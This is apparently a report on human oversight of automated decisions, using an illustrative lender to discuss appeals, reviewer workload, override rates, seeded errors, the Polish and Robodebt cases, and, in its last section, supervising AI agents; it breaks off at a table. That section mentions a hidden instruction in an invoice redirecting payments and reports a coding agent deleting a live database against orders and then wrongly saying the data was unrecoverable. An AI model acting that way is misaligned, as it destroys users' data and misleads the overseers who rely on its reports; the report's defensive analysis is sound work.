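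Experiments on trust, most of them about hiring, have produced results more favorable to human oversight. *In Algorithms We Trust?* (Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz, 2024) reports an online experiment with 416 people on how applicants see hiring decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or an algorithm with a human in the loop. People trusted the combination more than either the algorithm or the person alone. When they trusted the decision-maker more, they also found the employer more attractive. A University of Münster database lists the paper as not peer reviewed.

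Real applicants also learn whether they got the job, and this seems to change what reassures them. In a study from Moritz (2025), *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, 483 people in Germany applied for a trainee post at an invented company. They solved 24 short puzzles online while a chat window gave them feedback. Each believed a manager, an algorithm, or an algorithm followed by a manager was deciding. The researchers then accepted or rejected them at random, and told half of them the criteria, such as speed, accuracy and the number of vacancies.

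The table shows the effects on trust, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship. The first two rows are comparisons with a manager deciding alone.

| What people believed or learned | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decided alone | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.17 |
| An algorithm assessed them and a manager decided | +0.20 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| They learned the criteria | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.17 |

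The combination beat a manager alone only among people who got the job, while hearing the criteria helped only those who were rejected. One explanation is that people credit themselves for success and blame the process for failure, so rejected applicants have more use for an account of the process. However, the evidence that the two groups differ is weak. If the outcome made no difference, gaps this large would occur about 5 per cent of the time for the human in the loop and 10 per cent of the time for the criteria.

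Rejected people gave the algorithm higher trust ratings when it was combined with a manager. They rated the algorithm alone 0.37 points below a manager on the trust scale and the combination 0.10 points above, so they did not trust the combination much more than an ordinary human decision. Moritz gives no significance test for the difference of almost half a point between the algorithm alone and the combination.

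The people who solved the most puzzles trusted the process least. This may be partly because the feedback was random, and good performers were more likely to notice. An employer whose process looks arbitrary could put off the applicants it most wants.

Kares, König and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, studied trust among decision-makers rather than the people decided about. Their participants, mostly psychology students, played managers who received a shortlist of 12 people, for a job in the first experiment (170 participants) and for bonus payments in the second (154). A human resources employee, an automated system, or the two together had supposedly drawn up the list. Participants accepted or rejected it, then rated their trust in its source.

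In both experiments, people trusted the combination of employee and system about as much as the employee alone. They trusted it more than the system alone by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large difference. But who drew up the list had no detectable effect on whether people rejected it. Across the conditions, 36 to 39 per cent rejected the hiring list and 22 to 30 per cent rejected the bonus list. When the list consisted mostly of men, people trusted its source less, and a human's involvement did not change this reaction.

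Moritz also combined 53 earlier studies of personnel decisions, with 24,578 participants. People reacted worse to full automation than to a human decision, with an average correlation of −0.16. When software only supported a person, the correlation was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. But opinions of the employer suffered about as much when software supported a person as when it decided alone. Nearly all the studies used imagined scenarios, so they show how people expect to feel about such decisions.

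An experiment at the University of Kansas had a similar result. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that participants applied for a job online, were accepted or rejected, and were told that the decision-maker was unbiased. They generally welcomed the decision if a manager made it, with or without an algorithm's help, but doubted that an algorithm alone could be unbiased.

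### Admitting that AI took part

Larkfield often has to tell applicants about the software because the law requires notice of many automated decisions. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives examples from this work, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that she used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using it 20 per cent less.

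Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann found that it still fell, but by less, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate.

In a second paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same researchers try to explain why disclosing AI use reduces trust. In their example, a manager admits that she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she has departed from the normal way of hiring, avoided the effort, and presented a judgement that isn't really her own. In their experiment, disclosure made people seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, and these impressions accounted for the loss of trust.

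If that explanation is right, disclosure should reduce trust most where people expect personal effort. Borrowers have long known that lenders use credit scores, so Larkfield may lose little trust by mentioning its model. It may lose more by admitting that AI wrote a letter of sympathy to a customer in arrears. None of the experiments tested this. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some ways of disclosing AI use lowered trust, and describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article.

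Staying silent about the use of AI is risky even where it is legal. Ober reports that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. In an article on the University of Arizona's website, the researchers say nobody knows whether the loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common.

A firm that must disclose its use of automated decisions should look for the most useful way to do so. Larkfield can tell applicants before they apply that software will score them, which data it uses, and who can change the result. Some will trust it less. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a person who learns that a model with a 14 per cent error rate is assessing her has good reason to be a little warier.

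### Trust that nobody has earned

In Moritz's experiment, no algorithm assessed the 483 applicants and no manager made the final decision about them. Kares and colleagues told participants only that an employee and a system worked in "cooperation", not what either one did. In both cases, briefly mentioning a human was enough to raise trust. This is uncomfortable, because a lender could get the same effect by having a reviewer confirm whatever the system recommends.

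Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Humanwashing*. The title plays on "greenwashing", where a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. They trace the loop to control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to a machine. A person in that circuit can see what is happening and steer it. A loan decision has no such return path, so the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a control that may not exist. The law can also reward use of the phrase, as Wagner warned.

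The paper proposes checking whether the human in any claim of human involvement helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If she takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect she has and what evidence there is for it. The paper argues that the claim is likely to be humanwashing if she has no evident effect, but it doesn't measure how many firms do this.

The objection is a reason for Larkfield to drop the slogan, but not the reviewer. Applicants are better off with a fallible reviewer than with none, provided that she can hear something the form left out and act on it. Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can complement each other, if somebody checks the results. Larkfield can meet their test by replacing the slogan with a statement that applicants could hold it to: "A member of staff reads every refusal before we send it. Last year she changed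 6 in every 100." If she actually changed none, her review may not be protecting applicants, and that matters more than the wording of the letter.

A person's choice, like a human review, can be a formality. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adapts a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Someone who opts takes on a life-changing decision as her own, while someone who drifts enters a new situation through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. Ji argues that AI systems can make people appear to opt when they are drifting, as when they accept a recommendation, comply with an assessment or fail to appeal.

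Ji is writing about careers and callings, but the worry also applies to legal rights to refuse automated decisions. Suppose Larkfield lets applicants choose a human decision instead of the software's. If the software answers in a minute, the human takes three weeks, and nobody explains how the results differ, almost everyone will pick the software. Larkfield couldn't then cite their choice as evidence that they approve of it. But the firm can offer a better choice. If the wait were two days and Larkfield explained plainly when a person is likely to help, many applicants would still choose the software, and their choice would be some evidence of approval. Ji's standard is also too demanding for a small loan, which rarely changes anyone's life, though it fits a mortgage or a dismissal better.

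### An appeal that can change the result

An appeal tests all of this, because it begins after the applicant has been refused. For example, a care worker asks Larkfield for €4,000 to buy a car. The software scores her poorly because of two missed payments, and a reviewer confirms the refusal. The payments were for a phone contract she had already cancelled, and the phone company has since admitted its mistake.

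Larkfield emails her the same day to explain that software calculated a score, that an employee confirmed the refusal, and that she can appeal free of charge by replying within 30 days. This information belongs near the top of the email, not in a privacy notice she would have to look for.

She also gets reasons she can use. Larkfield tells her that it would have approved the loan without the missed payments, and lists the facts it relied on, so she can see which company reported the missed payments. Research on recourse, which Ji reviews, holds that a reason should point to something the person can realistically change. "Your income is too low" may be true, but she can't act on it this month. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that to contest an outcome, people need to know why the organisation built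 the system and uses it, as well as the reasons for the outcome. Larkfield might explain that it counts missed payments because past customers who had them defaulted more often, and that its software can't tell a disputed bill from an unpaid one. If she had disputed the bill, she could then argue that it shouldn't count against her.

Next, she needs a way to send new evidence. She attaches the phone company's letter and adds two sentences of her own. If a page is missing, Larkfield calls her instead of rejecting the appeal. Software can recalculate the score without the missed payments, but a person has to read the letter and decide whether it settles the matter.

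The person handling the appeal shouldn't be the reviewer who confirmed the refusal, since that reviewer would have to find fault with her own work. The appeal handler reads the care worker's evidence before looking at the score, and can grant the loan herself. If she needs a signature from a manager who never sees the letter, the manager is making the decision without the care worker's evidence.

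Larkfield promises to answer appeals within ten working days, because a seller won't hold a car for long. To enforce this deadline, it sends any overdue appeal to the head of lending the next morning. Its answer specifically addresses the phone company's letter. If Larkfield still refuses, it explains why the letter wasn't enough and names the outside body that takes complaints.

Even after a successful appeal, the credit agency still holds the wrong record, and the next lender will refuse her too unless the agency corrects it. Other applicants may also have lost loans over the same company's bills. To treat applicants consistently, Larkfield should search for those refusals and reopen them. Otherwise, only the people who complain will get the right decision.

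### Figures that show whether appeals work

Suppose Larkfield refuses 2,000 applications in a month. It receives 40 appeals, changes 14 of the decisions, and typically takes six working days to decide an appeal. If each appeal takes half an hour to review, all 40 take 20 hours, less than one day's casework for the five reviewers.

Some refused applicants never noticed that they could appeal, some expected no one to listen, and some borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so the 2 per cent appeal rate does not show that the other 98 per cent accepted the decision. To estimate how many of the 1,960 unappealed refusals were wrong, Larkfield can have experienced staff recheck a random sample of them. If they find 16 wrong decisions in 200, the central estimate is about 157 wrong refusals, with a plausible range of about 100 to 250. On the central estimate, the appeals corrected only one wrong refusal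 in 12.

Larkfield could also send half of the refused applicants a clearer notice with a one-click appeal. Suppose that of 1,000 people who get the old notice, 20 appeal and 7 succeed, and of 1,000 who get the new one, 60 appeal and 21 succeed. The success rate is 35 per cent in both groups, so the extra appeals were as well founded as the others, and the old notice was discouraging sound borrowers from appealing.

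The share of appealed decisions that handlers change is ambiguous as well. A very low share may mean that handlers confirm refusals by habit, while a high share may mean that the original decisions are poor or that only people with overwhelming evidence appeal. Reading a few upheld refusals in full can help show whether the handler dealt with what the applicant sent.

The slowest cases and the number of people who give up while waiting matter more than the average time taken. Larkfield should also compare all these figures across groups. If applicants who use the German website in translation are refused as often as others but appeal half as often, Larkfield should probably fix the refusal letter first.

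## Setting up and auditing the reviewer's job

An appeal can succeed only if the person handling it is able to change the decision, and the same goes for the reviewer who saw the case first. Whether she is able to depends largely on how her employer sets up her job. (Larkfield's figures in this section are illustrative.)

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

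- She has the power to change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- She knows enough about the case, the system and the effects of stepping in.
- She is free to choose what to do and able to carry it out, which includes being alert enough to concentrate.
- She wants to reduce the risk, and conflicting interests don't outweigh that aim.

The researchers, who come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, arrived at these conditions through argument rather than experiment. They treat the conditions as matters of degree, so someone who checks late-fee refunds needs less knowledge than someone who checks mortgages. But a firm can't make up for a missing condition by strengthening another. Two government systems, in Poland and Australia, show how a reviewer can have formal authority and still protect hardly anyone.

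### Poland: a power that staff rarely used

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups by how close they seemed to finding work. The software scored them on 24 questions, eight of which it answered from existing records. A counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the lowest group, which job centres offered little help. Counsellors could change the result if they disagreed with it.

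*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, although about half of them had done so at least once. To change a result, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software warned her that it recorded every change. The ministry could then check these changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the system, reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

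*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, says that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors therefore could not freely use their power to intervene.

The counsellors also had too little time to learn about each case. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left about 20 seconds per question.

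*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, argues that earlier research on oversight focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the circumstances they work in. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on counsellors' oversight. A course on automation bias would not have removed the on-screen warning or lengthened the interviews. The system ended in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use.

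### Robodebt: targets that rewarded volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It began as a pilot in 2015, according to the public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Software compared the income people had reported with averages calculated from tax office data. Averaging spreads a year's income evenly, so someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned wages while claiming.

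The Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the Robodebt scheme (The New Daily, 2023). In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review because policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate the fourth condition, because staff could in theory understand and override the results, but their employer's goals conflicted with protecting the people who received the notices.

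Testimony to the inquiry suggests that reviewers often lacked the necessary knowledge too. Luke Baker, a review officer, said that debts arrived without the explanation the debt team had previously supplied, and that staff had no training in reviewing them. He found the basis for the debts "bizarre or magical", InDaily (2023) reports. A reviewer who can't find out how the software calculated a debt can hardly judge whether it is right.

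The role of targets is partly disputed. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, the department denies that staff working on income reviews had to meet weekly targets. But Karen Harfield, a former general manager at the department, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022). Both accounts could be true, because a budget target can influence a reviewer through her manager's priorities even if nobody gives her a weekly number. A firm should therefore look at the targets of everyone above her as well as her own.

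### A job that meets the conditions

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its report into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The EDPS wrote it so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and says it isn't a formal test of legal compliance. A private lender can still use it to design a reviewer's job. The table covers six of the measures.

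| Measure | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority to override | Managers forbidding or punishing overrides | Poland shows the harm that fear does, but also that formal permission isn't enough |
| A limit on cases per shift | Reviews too short to find anything | Aviation research links time pressure to automation bias, but doesn't show what the limit should be |
| A second reviewer for grave decisions | One person's slip or prejudice | Plausible, if the two decide independently |
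| Power to stop the system | The same fault recurring in thousands of cases | The EDPS cites no direct test |
| Logs of outputs, decisions and overrides | Mistakes that nobody can trace | An audit needs them, but in Poland they deterred overrides |
| A fresh look at the review process after each model update | Training and limits that suit only the old model | The EDPS cites no direct test |

The EDPS says that the design of oversight should be based on evidence, but it supports these measures mostly with cases and arguments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Practising on the system's failures and deciding before seeing its answer have better support, because researchers have tested both in experiments. The six measures are sensible precautions, and most are cheap, but Larkfield shouldn't assume that its reviews work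 just because it has adopted them.

Written authority means the reviewer's job description says she may change any recommendation. Larkfield should also make it as easy to disagree with the software as to agree. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because she doubts she can explain herself well enough. If Larkfield asks for one sentence of reasons for every decision, including those that follow the software, an override no longer means extra work. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 500 cases a month takes about four hours.

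The second reviewer is more complicated than it looks. The checklist recommends one for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings, and a documented way to settle disagreements. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the machine's errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of its correct decisions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The result depends on the rule for combining their answers:

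| Rule | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can overturn the machine | 75% | about 4% |
| Both must agree to overturn it | 25% | 0.04% |
| An equally good third reviewer settles disagreements | 50% | about 0.1% |

The third reviewer removes nearly all the false overrides but catches no more errors than one person working alone. To catch more, she needs more time or information than the first two had. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, especially if the second can see the first one's answer, so the gains will probably be smaller. The EDPS describes a version of the second review in which both people work in parallel and neither knows what the other decided.

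The power to stop the system ("stop-the-line" authority in the checklist) deals with faults that no case-by-case review can fix. Suppose a reviewer notices in one morning that the software has counted transfers between applicants' own accounts as salary in three files. She can correct those three, but the same fault may affect hundreds of approvals that go out without review. With stop-the-line authority, she can pause automatic approvals for two hours while somebody investigates. If the alarm is false, the pause delays about 120 loans. She also needs a promise that a false alarm won't count against her.

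A model update can make reviewers' training obsolete, because they may have learned to look for faults that the new version no longer has. The checklist therefore includes a review of the oversight process after every update. At Larkfield, this could mean comparing the new model's errors with the old one's and replacing the practice cases before automatic approvals resume.

None of the listed measures can make a reviewer care. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on what makes work satisfying and suggests that stimulating tasks and autonomy may help people form the right intentions, but it acknowledges that design can't stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to understand the cases, or override correct outputs just to feel needed.

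Larkfield should at least avoid creating the conflict itself by paying reviewers according to how many files they close or loans they grant. Even that may not be enough, since the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. Managers therefore have to tell reviewers that preventing wrong decisions is in the firm's interest, and act accordingly when an override loses the firm a profitable loan.

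### How many hours the work takes

Larkfield's threshold sends 500 approvals a month to reviewers, and about a quarter of them are wrong. Because these are difficult cases, Larkfield allows 15 minutes for each instead of the usual ten:

500 × 15 minutes = 7,500 minutes = 125 hours a month

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on casework has about 120 hours a month, so these approvals need slightly more than one full-time person. Larkfield also wants a second review of the 40 largest loans, which adds ten hours, and 40 test cases, which add another ten. That brings the total to 145 hours, before allowing for holidays or sickness. The longer reviews raise the threshold from 7.7 to 9.6 per cent, but these cases have a 25 per cent chance of error, which is still well above it.

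At 15 minutes per case, the limit is 24 cases per six-hour shift, and it matters most in busy months. If an advertising campaign raises the number of cases to 750 and review time stays at 125 hours, each case gets ten minutes. Reviewers will hurry when the queue has to be empty by Friday, even if nobody decides to shorten the reviews.

With a firm limit, managers have to make that choice openly. They can move reviewers from other work, let some applicants wait, or release the approvals where a review would save least. They can't release a refusal that legally needs a person's involvement. Larkfield should write down in advance which of these options it will use, because managers will probably drop the limit in the first busy week if they have no plan for the remaining cases.

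### Why the override rate misleads

The EDPS suggests tracking how often staff override the system, along with how many errors they detect. The first figure is much easier to get because the log already contains it, so managers may be tempted to use it alone. Suppose two teams each review the same 500 approvals, of which 125 are wrong and 375 are right:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 20% |
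| False override rate (f) | 2% | 12% |
| Machine errors corrected | 62.5 | 25 |
| Correct approvals wrongly changed | 7.5 | 45 |
| Total overrides | 70 (14%) | 70 (14%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 70 | 145 |

(Some figures end in .5 because they are averages.) Both teams override decisions at the same rate, but Team B leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions as Team A, and 20 more than there would have been without any review.

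With e again standing for the machine's error rate,

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Many combinations of d and f give the same override rate, so it can't show how good the reviewers are. The rate also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If a better model got 10 per cent of these approvals wrong instead of 25 per cent, Team A's override rate would fall from 14 to 6.8 per cent, although its reviewers were working just as well. A manager might wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

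A low override rate alone does not show whether staff are checking. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases.

Staff can also change an outcome without overriding the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that Polish counsellors were critical of the algorithm and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. They had plenty of opportunity to do so. For instance, the form had no option for someone who gave homelessness as the reason for being out of work, so the counsellor had to choose another reason, such as "too much competition". At Larkfield, a reviewer who doubts a score might re-enter a bonus as regular salary to get the score she thinks is right. The log should therefore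 record changes to the inputs as well as overrides.

An override rate is most harmful when used as a target. A team required to override 14 per cent of cases could meet the target by changing 70 decisions at random. It would correct about 17 errors and reverse about 53 correct approvals, leaving 160 wrong decisions. The rate is more useful as a warning. If it suddenly doubles, someone should find out whether the model, the applicants or the reviewers have changed.

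To learn more from the log, Larkfield can have experienced staff recheck a sample of decisions. The checklist gives 10 per cent as an example and asks for different types of outcome in the sample. At Larkfield, 10 per cent would be about seven overrides and 43 accepted approvals a month. Team A would typically have been right in six of the seven overrides and Team B in two or three. Among the accepted approvals, the staff would find about six errors for Team A and ten for Team B. The sample needs both groups because overrides alone would not reveal the errors that reviewers missed. With such small samples, Larkfield would need several months of results before it could rely on the difference between the teams.

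### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that a firm places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners immediately learn whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS believes this keeps them alert, but gives no figures for how much it helps.

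Suppose Larkfield's reviewers catch 100 of 200 seeded errors. The detection rate is 50 per cent, and the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for a proportion is

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

If reviewers catch half of 200 seeded errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate is 0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about 43 to 57 per cent. At 20 seeded errors a month, it takes ten months to reach this precision. The test is much less informative about individuals. If five reviewers see 40 errors each and one of them catches 20, her true rate could be from about 35 to 65 per cent, so Larkfield shouldn't rank her against a colleague who caught 23.

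The test also needs sound cases, where the machine is right, because a reviewer who overrode every file would catch every seeded error. Larkfield therefore budgeted for 40 test cases a month, half of them sound. If reviewers wrongly change 4 of 200 sound cases, the false override rate is 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 5 per cent.

The checklist allows such tests only when they don't harm individuals or the operators' performance. Meeting that condition takes more care with a loan than with an X-ray image. If Larkfield planted a wrong recommendation in a live application and the reviewer missed it, a real person could get the wrong decision. It is safer to use invented applicants, or copies of closed files with the identifying details changed.

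The software should mark each test case in a field that the reviewer can't see, and block the letter, the payment and any report to a credit agency that would normally follow her decision. A reviewer may want to phone the applicant, so the number should lead to a colleague who knows the details of the invented case. Otherwise she will either identify the test immediately or be unable to do her job properly. Larkfield must keep the test cases out of its business figures and the model's training data, and count them towards the daily limit so that real applicants don't get less time.

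Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and should hear their results the same day. If the scores determine bonuses, reviewers will learn to recognise test files instead of bad loans. Larkfield would do better to use the scores for training and for checking whether the job itself works.

The result also depends on which errors Larkfield plants. A file that lists an income of €900,000 for a part-time cleaner is easy to catch, so even a poor team would score well on 200 files like it. The seeded errors should resemble those the machine has made, in roughly the same proportions. They can't include kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet, so Larkfield still needs the monthly recheck of real decisions.

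The number of seeded errors also matters, because reviewers who see more errors than usual might become more alert, and the test would then overstate how many they normally catch. This is more likely when errors are rare. Seeding 20 errors in a set of 500 routine approvals with a 1 per cent error rate would raise the number of errors from 5 to 25. In a queue where a quarter of the approvals are already wrong, 20 more will hardly change what reviewers expect.

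### Who takes the blame

Suppose a reviewer approves a €20,000 loan and the payslips turn out to be forged. Her name is in the log, so she is the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the EDPS quotes Elish.

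The EDPS also describes a fatal crash in which blame is difficult to assign, because the safety driver did something wrong but the company had given her a job in which a lapse of attention was likely. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was watching the road.

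Sterz and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has power, knowledge and self-control, the first three of their conditions. A reviewer who had four minutes and couldn't open the payslips was therefore not responsible for missing the forgery, whatever her job description said. The manager who set the workload may have been responsible. Responsibility can also be shared, so finding the manager at fault doesn't automatically clear the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition doesn't settle who is legally liable.

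People may notice when their responsibility is only nominal. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than those who had one. A loan reviewer who thinks her decision makes no difference may put less effort into it, although the experiment didn't test this.

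The checklist's remedy is a root-cause review after every failure, which looks for the underlying reasons instead of stopping at the last person who touched the case. The EDPS gives the example of a controller who misses a critical alert. The useful question is why the system produced more alerts than she could manage. For the forged payslips, Larkfield should use its logs to find out:

- what the reviewer's screen showed, and whether she could open the original documents;
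- how long she had for the case, and how many others she handled that day;
- whether she had authority to refuse or delay the loan, and whether anyone had discouraged her from using it;
- whether the model or the form had changed since her last training;
- which targets she and her manager were trying to meet.

Larkfield can also test three other reviewers on the same file under the same conditions. If they miss the forgery too, replacing the first reviewer won't solve the problem.

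A firm can investigate the system and still hold people to account for real misconduct, even though almost any failure has a cause somewhere in the organisation. In Australia, the Royal Commission examined Robodebt as a whole and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which then heard from more than 40 witnesses in a separate investigation. At Larkfield, a reviewer who approved a friend's loan should face discipline even if the review also finds that nobody checked for conflicts of interest.

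The review should end with a specific change, a person responsible for making it and a deadline. If the forgery got through because the screen showed only the software's summary of the payslips, Larkfield could display the originals next to the summary. It can then add similar forgeries to the seeded errors and see whether reviewers catch more of them than before.

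## Overseeing AI agents that carry out whole tasks

A reviewer at Larkfield gets one case at a time, with one output that she can accept or change. The work of an AI agent doesn't arrive in that form. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as an email account or a payment system, with limited supervision. Given a supplier's invoice, it might find the order, compare the delivery note, email the supplier about a missing item, correct the accounts and schedule the payment. (Larkfield's figures are illustrative here too.)

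Many firms plan to use agents before they have worked out how to supervise them. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, which TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites, 74 per cent of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21 per cent of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. Deloitte sells advice on adopting and governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in both findings. Respondents also rated their own governance, which people seldom underrate, so even 21 per cent may be too high.

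### Errors over many steps

The more steps a task has, the less likely an AI agent is to complete it without a mistake. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it has about an 82 per cent chance of getting the whole task right. If each invoice took 20 such steps, about 182 out of 1,000 invoices a month would contain at least one mistake. For 99 per cent of invoices to be free of mistakes, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time, or make only one error in about 2,000 steps.

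Assuming that errors are independent is fairly pessimistic. If no invoice ever had two errors, 80 per cent of invoices would have no errors, but if all the errors fell on the same few badly scanned invoices, 99 per cent would have none. Agents can also detect and repair some of their mistakes. An agent that repaired half would get about 90 per cent of invoices right.

The calculation doesn't show how far a mistake can spread. Suppose the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order at step 3. It may then carry out the remaining 17 steps perfectly, and a person who looks only at step 14 will find nothing wrong. The ICO has warned that inaccurate information or bias could spread along the chain and affect later decisions, as the law firm TLT reports in *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor made a similar point in a podcast, according to Slaughter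 and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

So here too, Larkfield has to estimate the chance of error for the whole task. If it applied the 7.7 per cent review threshold from the loan example to each step, no step would trigger a review, because each has only a 1 per cent chance of error. Yet the whole task has an 18 per cent chance of going wrong.

Some tasks contain no single decision to review. Suppose an agent collects documents from loan applicants. It asks a self-employed woman for her tax returns, marks them as incomplete, sends a reminder to an address she rarely checks, and closes the file after 14 days. She doesn't get the loan, even though none of the steps looks like a refusal.

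### Setting limits for an invoice agent

Larkfield first has to choose what the agent may read and change. The invoice agent needs the invoice inbox, the orders and the delivery notes, but not loan files or payroll. It needs to be able to propose payments, but not to change the bank account on a supplier's record. Outsiders write the invoices, so a fraudster could hide an instruction to the agent in one, for instance to send future payments to a new account. The agent can't carry out that instruction if it can't change suppliers' bank details.

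Limiting an agent's access is more reliable than telling it what not to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, he had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then produced a message wrongly stating that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. If Replit had done this from the start, the agent could not have reached the live data even if it ignored the instruction.

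The next choice is which actions need a person's approval. Larkfield has already decided to have a person handle invoices that don't match the order or that give new bank details. It might also require approval for the agent's first payment to a supplier and for any payment above €5,000. The approver should phone the supplier on the number already on file, because a fraudster would put his own number on the invoice.

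A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent can make many payments. Suppose the bank is slow to confirm a €900 payment, and the agent sends it 40 times. Every payment is under the €5,000 limit, but Larkfield overpays by €35,100. A limit of €5,000 a day for each supplier would block the sixth payment. The payment system should enforce this limit, so that it holds even when the agent malfunctions.

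Larkfield should also list which actions it can undo. It can correct an entry in its accounts, but it can't recall an email, and money sent to the wrong account may not come back. The AI developer Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But nearly half of those actions were in software engineering. Every paid invoice involves a payment, so if handling one takes 20 steps, at least 5 per cent of the agent's actions are hard to undo. Holding the agent's payments at the bank until four o'clock the next day would give somebody time to cancel them.

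The log should record what the agent read, what it did or tried to do, who authorised it, and which version of the model it used. The agent must not be able to edit this log. The ICO has asked for evidence on subjects including tamper-evident logs, ways to identify each agent, and ways to keep its sessions separate, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

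Every agent needs an owner, a named employee who answers for its purpose and permissions. At Larkfield this could be the head of accounts, who knows what a normal month of payments looks like. Other employees should also be able to stop the agent, including a clerk who notices something odd while the owner is on holiday. Cancelling the agent's access to the payment system is more reliable than sending it an instruction to stop. A sudden stop can leave invoices half processed, for example marked as paid when no money has been sent, so whoever stops the agent needs a list of its unfinished tasks.

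### Four ways to supervise the work

Even with these limits, a business still has to decide how much of the agent's ordinary work a person should review. The table compares four ways to do this for 1,000 invoices a month, with 20 actions per invoice.

| Method | Time a month | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
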